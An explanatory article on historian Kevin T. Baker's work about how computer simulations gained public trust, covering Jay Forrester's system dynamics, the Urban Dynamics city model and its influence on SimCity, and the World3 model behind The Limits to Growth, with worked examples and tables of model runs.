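# Kevin T. Baker on the history of computer modeling, from Urban Dynamics and The Limits to Growth to AI

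## Baker's career and writings, and how system dynamics works

Kevin T. Baker is a historian of computing who studies how computer simulations of cities and the world gained authority in public life. A simulation model is a set of equations that a computer solves step by step to show how a system might behave over time. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the engineer Jay Forrester and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built such models, first of a city and then of world population, industry and resources, and offered the results as a guide to policy. Baker has written about those models and the arguments they provoked, and more recently about government computing and artificial intelligence (AI).

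### Baker's work

Baker worked at the National Archives and in information technology before entering academia, according to Baker's personal website. Baker completed a PhD in history at Northwestern University in 2019, with a dissertation supervised by Ken Alder, and then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher in the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. Some websites confuse Baker with the novelist and baseball historian Kevin Baker, who is a different person.

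The main writings, in order:

- "Model Metropolis" (early 2019), an essay in *Logic* magazine on Forrester's model of the city and its influence on the game SimCity. BatesLine's *Logic Mag* (2019), a blog post hostile to Baker's view, appeared that February.
- *World Processor* (2019), the dissertation, in which Baker covers computer modeling, the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* and the birth of sustainable development.
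- *Artificial Bureaucracy* (from August 2023), a newsletter that began as a history of government computing between 1945 and 1995.
- "Context Widows" (before March 2026), a newsletter essay on large language models, the AI systems that learn from text to produce text, and their place in science.
- "Kill Chain" (21 March 2026), a newsletter essay on military targeting software and the bombing of a school in Iran. *The Guardian* ran a revised version five days later.

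All of these works concern how a model's output comes to be trusted and acted on. Baker came close to stating this theme in a summary of the dissertation from their time as a research fellow. In *World Processors* (the working title was plural), Baker proposed to examine the methods and "presentation strategies" that modelers developed to produce "credibility and trust in their models". The research drew on paper archives, early digital records and reconstructions of the old models. A historian who works this way can compare what a model computed with what its builders told the public about it.

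The two essays on AI fit the same question, but readers have to make the connection themselves, since neither essay mentions Forrester or *The Limits to Growth*. In *Context Widows*, from Artificial Bureaucracy, the trusted output is a citation count, which began as a way to find important papers and became a way to judge the people who wrote them. In *Kill Chain*, Baker (2026) follows an out-of-date entry in a military database to an air strike.

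Baker draws a general link between old computing and new. In the newsletter's opening post, part of which the blog Roughly Daily reproduced in August 2023, Baker points out that governments have been computerizing their work for at least seventy years, and that law, negotiation and administrative habit shaped the results more than the machines did. Baker also thinks it is a mistake to compare machine intelligence to an individual mind, and that a better comparison is with the way a bureaucracy knows things and acts on them, writing that "the story of AI is the story of bureaucracy". This suggests what to examine, but does not by itself establish that people come to trust a language model in the same way as a 1970s simulation.

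### Forrester's path from gun control to the world

The models that Baker studied first all descend from the method of one engineer, Jay Forrester. Forrester grew up on a Nebraska ranch and arrived at MIT in 1939 as a graduate student in electrical engineering. During the Second World War he worked in a laboratory that developed controls for radar-guided anti-aircraft guns. The radar data was imperfect, so the engineers had to find ways to correct it continually and send the guns better information. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Many Careers of Jay Forrester*, this was his practical introduction to feedback. After the war he led the development of Whirlwind, a digital computer that began as a flight simulator and became the basis of SAGE, an American air defense system that lasted until the 1980s. In 1956 he moved to MIT's new school of management because he believed that many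 of the major problems in computing had been solved. He applied his method to companies in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), to cities in *Urban Dynamics* (1969) and to the planet in *World Dynamics* (1971). The last book grew out of a 1970 meeting of the Club of Rome, a loosely organized group looking for new approaches to social and environmental problems. Forrester sketched a model of the world on the flight home. His former student Dennis Meadows then assembled the team that built World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*.

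In *The World in a Machine*, Edwards traces the same sequence from factories to cities to "world dynamics", with a book on the general "principles of systems" along the way. Forrester had no training as a city planner or a demographer. On his view of the method, this was a smaller handicap than it sounds, because the same principles apply to any system of things that accumulate and drain away under the influence of feedback, including factories and cities.

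Forrester also wanted managers to do the modeling themselves. Operations research, a neighboring field that applied mathematics to practical decisions, relied on specialists who analyzed a problem in consultation with managers. Thomas and Williams (2009), in *The Epistemologies of Non-Forecasting Simulations, Part I*, argue that Forrester's approach makes most sense as a response to his new employer, which had spent five years looking for a distinctive way to teach management. They describe a shift in emphasis from analyzing one crucial problem to choosing which problems were crucial and forming policies around them. This may help explain why the method spread so easily into politics, where much of the work is choosing which problems to address.

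### Stocks, flows, feedback and delay

System dynamics is Forrester's method of simulating organizations, cities or the world as stocks, flows and feedback loops. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as a population, the goods in a warehouse or the ore left in the ground. A flow is the rate at which a stock rises or falls, such as births per year, shipments per week or tons mined per year. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) compares the diagram of such a model to the plan of an oil refinery, in which pipes connect tanks, valves regulate the pipes, and the level in one tank can open or close a valve elsewhere.

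To run the model, a computer applies one rule to every stock, over and over:

new stock = old stock + (inflow − outflow) × time step

In DYNAMO, the programming language that Phyllis Fox and Alexander Pugh wrote for Forrester's group in the early 1960s, the rule looks like this:

`V.K = V.J + DT * (IN.JK - OUT.JK)`

V is the stock, J and K mark two successive moments, JK is the interval between them, and DT is the length of that interval. Suppose a town has 100 people and its births exceed its deaths by 10% of the population each year. With a time step of one year, the new population is 100 + 10 × 1 = 110. With a step of half a year, the computer first gets 100 + 10 × 0.5 = 105. It then recalculates the net inflow as 10.5 people a year and gets 105 + 10.5 × 0.5 = 110.25. The results differ because the flow depends on the stock, which has changed by the middle of the year.

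That dependence is a feedback loop, a chain of causes that returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens the original change. In the town, more people have more children, who make the population larger still, so the loop strengthens the change. In a bucket with a hole in it, the loop weakens the change, because higher water runs out faster and this lowers the level. Calculating either quantity in a loop appears to require knowing the other one first. DYNAMO solves this by alternating between them. It uses the stock at one moment to calculate the flow over the next interval, then uses that flow to calculate the next stock.

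The update rule is bookkeeping and leaves little to argue about. In a closed town, people can enter the population only through birth and leave it only through death. The modeler's choices lie in the equations that set the flow rates, which are called auxiliary equations. According to American Scientist, these equations carry information rather than material, so no conservation law constrains them and they can take almost any mathematical form. For example, the modeler has to decide how strongly crowding affects the death rate, and whether the effect follows a straight line or a curve. Measurements can guide these decisions where they exist, but otherwise the modeler has to estimate.

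Delays cause much of the surprising behavior in these models. In the late 1950s Forrester studied why a General Electric refrigerator factory in Kentucky swung between booms and busts. He gathered weekly figures on orders, inventory, production and employees, and calculated their course by hand on a single notebook page. MIT Technology Review describes this as the first system dynamics simulation. Small shifts in demand led to disproportionate swings in production and employment because of how managers projected their needs and how long manufacturing took.

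When orders for refrigerators rise a little, the warehouse begins to empty, so managers raise production. The extra refrigerators take weeks to arrive. Meanwhile the warehouse keeps emptying, and managers raise production again. When all the refrigerators arrive, there are too many, so managers cut output and lay off workers, often going further than they need to. Modelers call this overshoot. It can happen even when each manager responds sensibly, because the information they respond to is already out of date.

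Forrester turned the lesson into a table game, now called the Beer Game, in which teams run a beer industry's supply chain and try to meet demand while holding little inventory. Even experienced executives almost always produce wild swings, and afterwards usually misdiagnose the cause. "There is nobody who can understand that system just by [casual] observation", Forrester told MIT Technology Review.

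This claim bears on Baker's question because it gives a reason to trust a model over the people who run the system. The game is fair evidence that intuition copes badly with delays, but weaker evidence for any particular model of a city or of the world. The players struggle with a system whose rules someone wrote down in advance, and a computer given those rules would track it exactly. No one has written down the rules by which a city works, so a modeler has to propose them, and they can be wrong even if the mayor's intuition is poor.

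### A worked example

A simple invented example shows how much a single assumption can affect a model's results. A population uses a nonrenewable resource, starting with 100 units in the first year. The population grows by 10% a year and use per person stays constant, so total use also grows by 10% a year. In the model, the resource is a stock with no inflow, the outflow is each year's use, and the time step is one year. World3 treats nonrenewable resources in a broadly similar way, as a stock that can only fall, at a rate that depends on population and use per person.

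The table tracks a store of 1,000 units and a store of 2,000. The last two columns show the smaller store again, but with each person using 20% less than the year before from the second year on.

| Year | Use in the year | Left of 1,000 | Left of 2,000 | Use in the year, with savings | Left of 1,000, with savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 1,900 | 100 | 900 |
| 4 | 133 | 536 | 1,536 | 68 | 666 |
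| 7 | 177 | 51 | 1,051 | 46 | 507 |
| 8 | 195 | runs out | 856 | 41 | 466 |
| 11 | 259 | – | 147 | 28 | 371 |
| 12 | 285 | – | runs out | 25 | 346 |

Without savings, the store of 1,000 units runs out in the eighth year, though more than half of it is left at the end of the fourth. Doubling the store adds only four years, because by then the population is using almost twice as much per year as it did at the start. Even a store ten times as large, 10,000 units, runs out in the twenty-sixth year. This is why exponential growth alarmed the modelers. If use keeps growing at a steady rate, an error in the estimate of how much ore is underground shifts the date of exhaustion by much less than one would expect, and even far more ore than the model assumes would not remove the problem.

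With the savings, the store of 1,000 units no longer runs out. Each year the population is 1.10 times as large and each person uses 0.80 times as much, so total use is 1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88 times that of the year before. However many years pass, the yearly amounts add up to less than 100 ÷ (1 − 0.88), or about 833 units.

How long the store lasts depends on how much people save. If use per person falls by 10% a year, the store runs out in the eleventh year, and if it falls by 15%, in the sixteenth. If it falls by somewhat more than 18%, the store never runs out. The timing of the response also matters, as in the refrigerator factory example. If people achieve the full 20% a year but start only in the sixth year, once they have noticed that the store is shrinking, it runs out in the ninth year, one year later than if they had done nothing.

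Each of these runs uses the same update rule and is arithmetically correct, but the rule cannot show whether savings of 20% a year are plausible. Over a long period they are not very plausible, because after twenty such cuts each person would be living on little more than 1% of the original amount. Steady growth of 10% is also a strong assumption, since it multiplies the population almost sevenfold in twenty years. The example also leaves out prices, which might rise as the store shrinks and push people to use less or look for substitutes. A modeler could add that as another feedback loop, but would then have to decide how strong to make it and how long people would take to respond.

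## Urban Dynamics and SimCity: how assumptions became policy advice and a game

Baker's essay "Model Metropolis", published in *Play*, the January 2019 issue of Logic magazine, follows the city model from Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* into American politics around 1970 and then into the computer game SimCity. Forrester's advice to cities depended heavily on the model's assumptions about why poor families move.

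### How the model city declines

The project began in February 1968, when John F. Collins, a former mayor of Boston, came to MIT as a professor of urban affairs. Forrester recalls in *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved* that Collins brought in people who knew cities well, and that the model grew out of their discussions. According to extracts from Baker's essay in Legally Sociable's *The urban theory behind SimCity* (2019), Forrester then spent months adjusting the model and ran a hundred or more experiments on it. After six months and more than 2,000 pages of teletype printout, he declared that he had reduced the problems of the city to 150 equations and 200 parameters, the fixed numbers the modeler must choose.

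The model has nine main stocks: three kinds of business, three kinds of housing and three groups of people. The people are managers and professionals, skilled workers, and the "underemployed", Forrester's word for the unemployed and the low-skilled. Buildings drop to lower categories as they age. In the version described in The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer From the Computer* (1971), premium housing becomes worker housing, which after about 50 years becomes housing for the underemployed. After roughly another 50 years, that housing becomes unfit to live in or the city clears it for new construction. Forrester ran the model for 250 simulated years. The city grows for the first hundred years, until it fills its land. After that there is little room to build, the buildings age, and the city stagnates.

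*Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) attributes this stagnation to a surplus of cheap housing, where most planners of the time saw a shortage. Factories employ fewer people as they age, while aging homes hold more because poorer families live in them more densely. The cheap homes draw low-income families into the city until jobs are so scarce that it is no better a place to live than anywhere else. By then the residents earn too little to maintain all the housing, and some of it stands empty while the rest is badly overcrowded. The empty buildings still take up land that businesses could use.

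This account depends on an assumption about migration. Forrester defines an area's attractiveness as the combined effect of everything that makes people move there or leave. If one area becomes more attractive than the others, people move in until crowding, unemployment or something else cancels the advantage. On this assumption, a city can improve one part of life only if another gets worse, unless conditions improve in the whole country.

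In an invented example far simpler than Forrester's model, a town has 1,000 cheap homes, 1,000 jobs and 1,000 low-income households. Its attractiveness is homes per household multiplied by jobs per household, which equals 1. Attractiveness everywhere else is also 1. If the town's attractiveness changes, households move in or out until it returns to 1, so the number of households settles at the square root of homes × jobs.

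| Change in the town | Homes | Jobs | Households | Homes per household | Jobs per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 210 new homes, nobody moves | 1,210 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| 210 new homes, households move in | 1,210 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| The same, on land that held 100 jobs | 1,210 | 900 | 1,044 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| 190 homes demolished | 810 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
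| 210 new jobs | 1,000 | 1,210 | 1,100 | 0.91 | 1.10 |

If nobody moves, new homes relieve crowding and do no harm. If households move in response, the new homes reduce the number of jobs per household, and the drop is larger if the homes displace a business. Demolishing homes raises jobs per household by 11%, but the town gains no jobs. The ratio rises because 100 households leave, and the calculation doesn't include what happens to them afterward.

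### Four kinds of aid, and a test in New York

Forrester tested four programs on the model city. The first provided jobs, either directly from the government or by busing the unemployed to employers in the suburbs. The second trained the lowest-income group, the third gave the city a federal subsidy, and the fourth built low-cost housing. He reported that all four ranged from neutral to harmful for the city's economy and, in the long run, for its low-income residents. In the model, any improvement eased the pressure for a while, but then more people arrived and the standard of living fell back to a barely tolerable level. Low-cost housing did the most damage because it both attracted people and used up land.

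The case against housing follows fairly directly from the migration assumption, but the case against job programs depends on more than that. In the small example above, new jobs leave the town more crowded but better employed. Forrester's harsher verdict comes from other relationships among the 150 equations. He built the model from what people knew and believed, rather than deriving the strengths of those relationships statistically from the records of real cities. He thought people already had enough information but could not work out its consequences.

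*An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City* (Rider, 1972) tested Forrester's conclusions on a real city. Rider started from Forrester's model and built an economic model of New York's housing market, using the city's own figures on housing stock, rents, operating costs and returns on capital. In Rider's model, restricting new construction and demolishing more slum housing drove the poor out of the city, as Forrester had found, because they could no longer get adequate housing. The policy had little effect on the number of jobs, upward mobility or the arrival of workers, the benefits that were supposed to justify it. Rider's work is also a model, and covers only one city, so it cannot settle the matter.

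Other critics responded sooner, including Garn and Wilson (1970), who wrote *A critical look at urban dynamics* for the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, a year after the book came out. They examined the model's bearing on public policy. In the same year, another researcher presented work on whether cheap housing draws unskilled migrants to a city.

### What the model left out, and Forrester's defense

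Baker's own complaint is that the simulated city had no neighborhoods, suburbs or racial conflict, according to a blog post on SimCity by the software company Glitch, which quotes the essay.

These omissions affect the results. In 1960s America, many employers and middle-class families were moving from cities to suburbs a few miles away. A model that contains only the central city counts these moves as losses and cannot be used to judge whether the suburbs should share their taxes or admit cheaper housing. Race matters even more, because Forrester's equilibrium depends on people being able to move to wherever conditions are better. Landlords, lenders and suburban governments kept Black families out of many such places. The crowded districts where these families lived could therefore stay worse than their surroundings for decades, and cheap housing there was less an attraction than one of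 the few options they had.

Forrester had a serious answer to such objections. He argued that people carry only a few selected ideas about a city in their heads, so everyone who votes for a law is already relying on a model. These mental models are vague, change during a conversation, and differ from person to person. An equation makes its assumptions explicit, so others can find and dispute them. Forrester also argued that people often misjudge how the parts of a system behave together, even when they understand each part. He reported that when he built a computer model from one person's beliefs, it usually did not behave as that person expected, even though they had agreed with every assumption.

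The reply is a good argument for writing assumptions down. Rider could test the housing policy because Forrester had published his model. The reply gives less support to that particular model, since an explicit assumption can still be false. Someone with a vague mental model of Detroit may also remember that white residents are leaving for the suburbs, but the equations include this only if the modeler put it there.

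*A Systemic Shift*, a study of Forrester's diagrams and their use in urban planning, argues that the drawings helped to conceal the political ideals in the model. A box for a housing program looks much like a box in a diagram of a factory. The reader sees a technical system and may not notice that somebody has decided whose welfare counts as the health of the city.

### How far the advice traveled

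Forrester's conclusions were unwelcome at MIT. He recalled a social science professor telling him, "I don't care whether you're right or wrong", because the results were unacceptable either way. In Baker's account, Forrester wanted to replace programs like those of the Great Society, President Lyndon Johnson's expansion of federal aid in the 1960s, with incentives to attract businesses and professionals to cities. Conservative and libertarian writers liked this message, as did officials in Richard Nixon's administration.

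On 7 October 1970, Forrester testified before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives on urban growth. That testimony became the 1971 paper, according to a note in a later version of Forrester (1971). The libertarian magazine *Reason* then reprinted the paper in two parts. The editor introduced the first, *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, by noting that it did not rest on explicitly libertarian values. Introducing the second, *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)*, the editor cautioned that Forrester's statements referred to his model and not necessarily to the real world, a distinction that few of Forrester's admirers made so clearly.

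The economist Albert Hirschman placed Forrester's paper in a much older tradition. In his 1988 lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, he traces what he calls the perverse effect, the claim that an attempt to improve society will bring about the opposite of what its supporters intend. Opponents of the English Poor Laws had made this claim about relief for the destitute. Hirschman thought that the harsh workhouse system of 1834 had discredited the argument for a long time, and that the argument needed a sophisticated new form to become respectable again, which Forrester's feedback loops provided. He called the paper a good example of "intellectual terrorism" because it opens with the claim that readers' minds are not equipped to understand the subject.

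Hirschman also doubted that perverse effects are common. More often, a side effect cancels only part of the benefit. Drivers who wear seatbelts may take more risks, but seatbelts are unlikely to increase deaths. For the model city, the question is how many extra households a new block of cheap homes attracts, compared with the number it houses. Hirschman did not examine the equations, and he overstated the paper's conclusion when he took it to mean that any attempt to improve society makes matters worse. Forrester thought that programs could succeed if they raised the quality of life in the country as a whole, and that good models would help governments design them.

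Baker connects the model's advice with "benign neglect", a phrase from a memo that Nixon's adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in January 1970. Moynihan suggested that the issue of race could benefit from a period of less heated talk, and critics soon used the phrase for the withdrawal of help from poor Black districts. The phrase clearly fits Forrester's recommendations, but the memo came before Forrester's appearance in Congress, and Moynihan had his own reasons for doubting the Great Society. Freemark's *Public Housing Ended in Failure during the 1970s*, a chapter that treats its title as a myth, begins with the Nixon administration's halt to new public housing in early 1973. That decision is also hard to attribute to Forrester, because he would have approved of it but so would many people who had never heard of him.

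The evidence that Forrester's model received attention is stronger than the evidence that it influenced decisions. Forrester testified, the press covered the model heavily, and *A Systemic Shift* traces the use of his methods in planning work at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. This is enough to conclude that the model lent scientific respectability to a position some officials already held. A historian would want something like a memo in which an official cites the model as a reason for a decision before claiming that it changed a policy.

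Followers of Forrester also applied the theory to five actual places. In Lowell, Massachusetts, they used it to show how a limited supply of land should shape policy. In Boston, they studied the gap that opens between a city's well-paid jobs and its cheap housing as the city ages. They used simple models of migration for Concord, and also applied the theory to Palm Coast, a new community in Florida. For Marlborough, another Massachusetts town, they built no formal model and argued from the theory in words, which is awkward for Forrester's claim that people cannot trace the consequences of such a theory without a computer. A participant's account of these cases is good evidence that local officials found the reasoning useful. Whether it left the towns better off is harder to say without similar towns for comparison.

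Some conservatives think Forrester was right. BatesLine contrasts the neighborhoods that planners destroyed in the era of the Great Society with the lively ones that grew up in more laissez-faire times. Urban renewal and highway building did flatten many working neighborhoods, though much of the clearance began under a 1949 housing law, well before Johnson. But demolition did most of the damage, and the policy that Rider tested, using Forrester's model as the starting point, called for demolishing more slum housing. Opponents of heavy-handed planning have reason to distrust that advice too.

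### From equations to SimCity

While designing maps for an earlier game, Will Wright found that he enjoyed the map editor and wanted to see its cities come to life. According to Grover (2022), in *Sim Games*, the urban planner Bruce Joffe pointed him to Forrester's work. Wright saw that Forrester's model had no geography. It held totals for population, jobs and housing, and could not show a player what would happen on a particular street.

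He therefore combined it with the cellular automaton, a grid of squares in which each square changes according to the state of its neighbors. The best-known example is John Conway's Game of Life, where squares switch on and off by a few simple rules and produce moving patterns. Pollution from a factory could now spread to the houses next door, while the game still kept citywide totals as Forrester had. In Kill Screen's *The Secret to a Believable Game City Isn't What You Think*, SimCity historian Chaim Gingold names these two traditions as the game's main technical ancestors.

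SimCity came out in 1989 and sold millions of copies. *The Life and Times of Maxis, Part 1* (2026) recounts that professors and city councils took it seriously. Some working planners have told the *Los Angeles Times* that it led them to their careers. Wright, however, said in an interview quoted in *When SimCity got serious* that "SimCity was always meant to be a caricature of the way a city works" and that he thought it hopeless to use such simulations for prediction.

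Forrester's influence on SimCity's method is clearer than his influence on its politics. Baker finds libertarian assumptions in the game, and readers have agreed. In *Leftist dynamics for city simulation games*, Hicks (2021) describes rereading Baker's essay while playing a later city game, Cities: Skylines, and starting to plan rules that would replace those assumptions. Yet the player of SimCity decides the use of every plot, builds the power stations and sets the taxes with no council or court to object, and few libertarians would want a mayor to have such powers. The game's bias is easier to see in what it rewards, mainly growth. Vincent Ocasla, an architecture student, spent years designing a city of six million in SimCity 3000 that had no water pollution, traffic or crime, but whose inhabitants lived in near captivity and died by the age of 55.

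Race is missing from the game, as it was from Forrester's model. One scenario puts the player in charge of Detroit in the early 1970s, a few years after one of the deadliest riots in American history. Play the Past's *Simulating Detroit, A City with Cars and Crime but No Races* points out that the scenario treats the city's troubles as a matter of crime and shows rioters as mobs without race or class. Wright may have inherited this omission from Forrester, or he may have made the same choice independently, since a designer of family entertainment had his own reasons to avoid race.

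Players imagined much of what SimCity left out. Extracts from *Building SimCity*, Gingold's history of the game, describe people building the seaport on the shore, although its location makes no difference to the simulated ship or citizens. Wright deliberately relied on players to imagine things that were easy for them to picture but that a computer could not simulate. This makes for a good game, but it also means that players may credit the program with knowledge they supplied themselves.

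### Why controls inspire trust

Baker had already argued in a 2017 article, *Simulation and "Seduction" at the Policy Interface*, that people often engineered this power to captivate for particular purposes. Earlier writers on simulation had tended to treat seduction as a danger of the medium. The sociologist Paul Starr, in *Seductions of Sim* (The American Prospect, 1994), worried about assumptions that users cannot see, both in games such as SimCity and in the models that governments use for their budgets. If Baker is right, one should also ask who designed the experience and what they wanted the user to believe or do.

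An example in Starr's essay fits Baker's argument. In the 1960s the sociologist James Coleman and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins University developed simulation games for teaching, which they wanted to hold students' attention. They meant one of them, Ghetto, to reveal the logic of inner-city life. SimCity's publisher, Maxis, later set up a division that made simulations for businesses, including one of an oil refinery. Neither case involves deception. A teacher or a company can have good reasons for making a model absorbing, but the user's absorption then reflects the designer's skill as well as the model's quality.

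Adjustable controls are an especially effective way to do this. Someone who reads a report can only accept or reject its conclusion, but someone with a slider for housing can raise it and watch unemployment rise, then lower it and watch unemployment fall. This feels like an experiment, and after twenty tries the user may be confident that cheap housing causes unemployment. But the result of a real experiment depends on the world and can surprise the experimenter, while every result here comes from the same equations. In the small town described earlier, the user could try a thousand different numbers of homes, and jobs per household would fall every time the number went up, because the formula makes it fall. None of those runs would show whether real families move to get cheap housing.

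Controls can legitimately be used to show that a model behaves absurdly under extreme conditions, or that its conclusion depends on a single doubtful number. For this the user needs access to the assumptions as well as the policies. A slider for how readily families move would let the user see how much the result depends on that guess, while a slider for new homes lets the user set policy for the town. Someone still has to collect figures on migration to learn which setting is correct, as Rider did for rents and housing.

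In Hayes (2012), the American Scientist article that compared such models to an oil refinery, Brian Hayes recalls being a young journalist when *The Limits to Growth* came out in 1972, with no way to run its model of the world. Twenty years later he could run the model on his desktop computer and change its settings himself. When he eventually went through its 150 equations, his confidence in its predictions did not increase.

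## World models and the controversy over The Limits to Growth

After modeling cities in *Urban Dynamics*, Forrester began modeling the world. This work led to World3, a far more famous model, and to an argument that continues today. Other groups responded with their own world models, which Baker's dissertation also covers.

### From the Club of Rome to World3

In April 1968, the Italian industrial manager Aurelio Peccei called a meeting to discuss humanity's long-term prospects, and the Club of Rome grew out of it. Its members believed that poverty, pollution, urban sprawl and inflation affected one another so strongly that governments could not deal with them one at a time. They wanted a model of these interactions, but according to Edwards, the Volkswagen Foundation had turned down their first proposal because its methods were too vague.

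Forrester offered a way around that objection. In June 1970 he attended the Club's first general meeting, at the suggestion of his MIT colleague Carroll Wilson, and invited the members to see his method. When the executive committee reached MIT three weeks later, he had a rough model running, called World 1. It had about 40 equations, and he had guessed at many of the relationships in it. Every run ended in collapse in the following century, whatever technical remedy he tried, which seemed to Peccei to confirm his fears. The foundation then approved an 18-month project with a grant of $250,000. Forrester published a revised version, World 2, in *World Dynamics*, while Dennis Meadows led a team of seventeen people from six countries in building the larger World3.

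Potomac Associates, a Washington policy research firm, published the team's account for general readers in 1972 as *The Limits to Growth*. It sold more than seven million copies in about thirty languages. The full technical description came out only in 1974. *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982), a review of five world models by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), quotes a critic who blamed pressure from the Club for this order of publication. The complaint has some merit, because *The Limits to Growth*, like Forrester, defends written models on the ground that others can check their assumptions, and for two years most readers had no practical way to do so.

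### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 has five main parts: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food production, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Each is a total or an average for the whole world, so the model doesn't distinguish between countries or between rich and poor.

The population loop described earlier drives growth, and so does a similar loop in industry, where some of what factories produce goes into building more factories. Hunger, pollution and the rising cost of scarce resources work against growth, but only after a delay. A newborn can't become a parent for about fifteen years, and some pollutants may take twenty years to harm anyone's health.

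For the standard run, the team assumed no great change in the way the world had worked since 1900. Industry grows until it needs an enormous supply of raw materials. As the better ores run out, mining takes up more capital and leaves less for new factories. Eventually investment can't keep up with the wear on existing factories, and industry shrinks. Farming shrinks too, because by then it depends on industry for fertilizer, pesticides and energy. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are still young, until the lack of food and medical care pushes up the death rate.

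The evidence for these links was uneven. The team had surveys from seventeen countries on how many children people wanted, but very little worldwide data on how pollution affects lifespan. They tried several possible curves for this effect in the model. The choice made little difference to the general pattern, so they settled on a curve they considered conservative, on which ten times as much pollution has almost no effect on lifespan and a hundred times as much has a large effect. They also adjusted the model until runs that began in 1900 roughly matched the historical record, as Edwards notes. The good match up to 1970 is therefore weak evidence for the model's projections after that date.

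### The main runs

The table gives the report's principal runs. In the runs from "Unlimited resources" to "All the technologies", the team kept adding remedies to see whether growth could continue.

| Run | What the team changed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Resources run short and industry collapses |
| Double resources | Twice the reserves in 1900 | Pollution cuts food production and raises the death rate |
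| Unlimited resources | Double reserves; from 1975, recycling cuts the raw materials needed per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution ends growth again |
| Pollution control | As above, with a quarter of the pollution per unit of output from 1975 | Farmland runs out and food falls short |
| Higher yields | As above, with double the yield from land from 1975 | Industry grows until pollution ends growth |
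| Birth control | Perfect, voluntary birth control from 1975 in place of the higher yields | Food falls short a decade or two later than with pollution control alone |
| All the technologies | Higher yields and birth control together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution end growth before 2100 |
| Constant population | Standard run, but births equal deaths from 1975 | Income rises quickly, then industry collapses as resources run out |
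| Stable world | Constant population from 1975 and constant industrial capital from 1990, with recycling, pollution control and soil care | No collapse; average income is about half the US level of the time |
| Gradual change | Similar policies from 1975, but with two-child families instead of an immediate halt to population growth | No collapse; a larger population with a lower standard of living |
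| Late start | The same gradual policies, from 2000 | Food and resources run short before 2100 |

The technological remedies fail in the model because growth cancels out a one-time improvement. The team made a single cut in 1975, reducing pollution per unit of output to a quarter of its previous level, while industry kept growing. Once output has quadrupled, which takes about 35 years at 4% growth a year, total pollution is back where it started. A second cut would gain more time, but the runs do not include one. As in the earlier example of the shrinking resource, the outcome depends heavily on whether people make one improvement or keep making them.

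The team stopped at a quarter because removing the last part of a pollutant usually costs far more than removing the first. At one beet sugar plant, cleaning up organic waste cost less than $1 a pound for the first 30% and $60 a pound by the time the plant had removed 95%. This is a good argument against counting on perfectly clean factories of the existing kind, but a weaker one against new processes that never produce the waste.

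### Objections, and the modelers' reply

Many economists thought the team had underrated human ingenuity and the way rising prices encourage substitutes. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) recount in *Recalibration of limits to growth* that William Nordhaus attacked the method in 1973 as measurement without data. Other critics showed that the results were sensitive to the starting values.

OTA similarly noted that technology cannot substitute for resources in World3. It also judged the model too coarse to support detailed policy. The critics whose views it collected disagreed about who would gain from an end to growth. Some thought it would benefit rich countries, while others thought it would require a radical leveling of incomes across the world. The 1972 report contained almost nothing about what should happen to poor nations.

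The modelers replied that they had never offered a forecast. *The Limits to Growth* says that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction" and calls the exact timing of events "not meaningful". The team left the vertical scales off the graphs to discourage readers from reading numbers off them. They thought the feedback loops produced the pattern of growth and collapse, and that better data would change the dates but not the pattern. OTA accepted the general distinction. It defined a conditional forecast as a statement of what is likely if certain assumptions hold, and thought that world models could provide such forecasts but not precise predictions.

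The reply works for the individual graphs, but less well for the book as a whole. *The Limits to Growth* also says that if the present system does not change in any major way, growth "will certainly stop within the next century". The world met that condition in 1972, and the team said that most policymakers were trying to keep it on the same course. Readers who took the book as a warning about what was going to happen therefore understood it nearly correctly.

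OTA found that the five studies broadly agreed that existing trends would bring growing difficulties and that technology alone would not be enough. They also agreed that no physical limit prevented the world from meeting everyone's basic needs, and that regional food shortages were much more likely than a global collapse. OTA did not reject world modeling, but its main caution was that the field had no generally accepted test of whether a model was realistic.

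### Baker's argument about the rival models

Without such a test, modelers had to earn trust in other ways, which Baker examines in his dissertation, *World Processor*. He argues in the abstract that the modelers' innovations in method were inseparable from their efforts to gain legitimacy in a contentious international arena. The dissertation covers the field's first decade in Western Europe, Latin America, the United States and Japan. The abstract doesn't include the cases behind his argument, but other accounts of the rival models contain relevant evidence.

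The Club of Rome's second model, the World Integrated Model, fits the argument well. Teams led by Mihajlo Mesarovic in Cleveland and Eduard Pestel in Hannover built it. According to OTA, the Club wanted the model to divide the world into regions, give advice that policymakers could use, and win more acceptance from scientists. It had ten regions. Its builders presented it to officials and at scientific meetings, and gave selected experts the technical documents, before they released a popular book in the fall of 1974. With World3, the popular book had come first. They also demonstrated the model by satellite link to prime ministers and other officials in at least 18 countries. By 1982 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had their own version for long-range military planning, with scenarios for superpower conflict and for a world in which the superpowers had to share power with other nations.

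The economist Wassily Leontief directed another model for the United Nations, which wanted to know whether physical limits stood in the way of its targets for economic growth. Some news reports said the results discredited *The Limits to Growth*, although the modelers said their work could not settle that debate. Their run based on existing economic arrangements produced rather gloomy results, which the UN's publications played down. For two other, more hopeful scenarios, the modelers set the goal of roughly halving the income gap between rich and poor countries by 2000, then solved the equations for the growth this would take, about 7% a year in the developing countries. Working out what a goal would require is a legitimate use of a model, but it doesn't show whether anyone will reach the goal.

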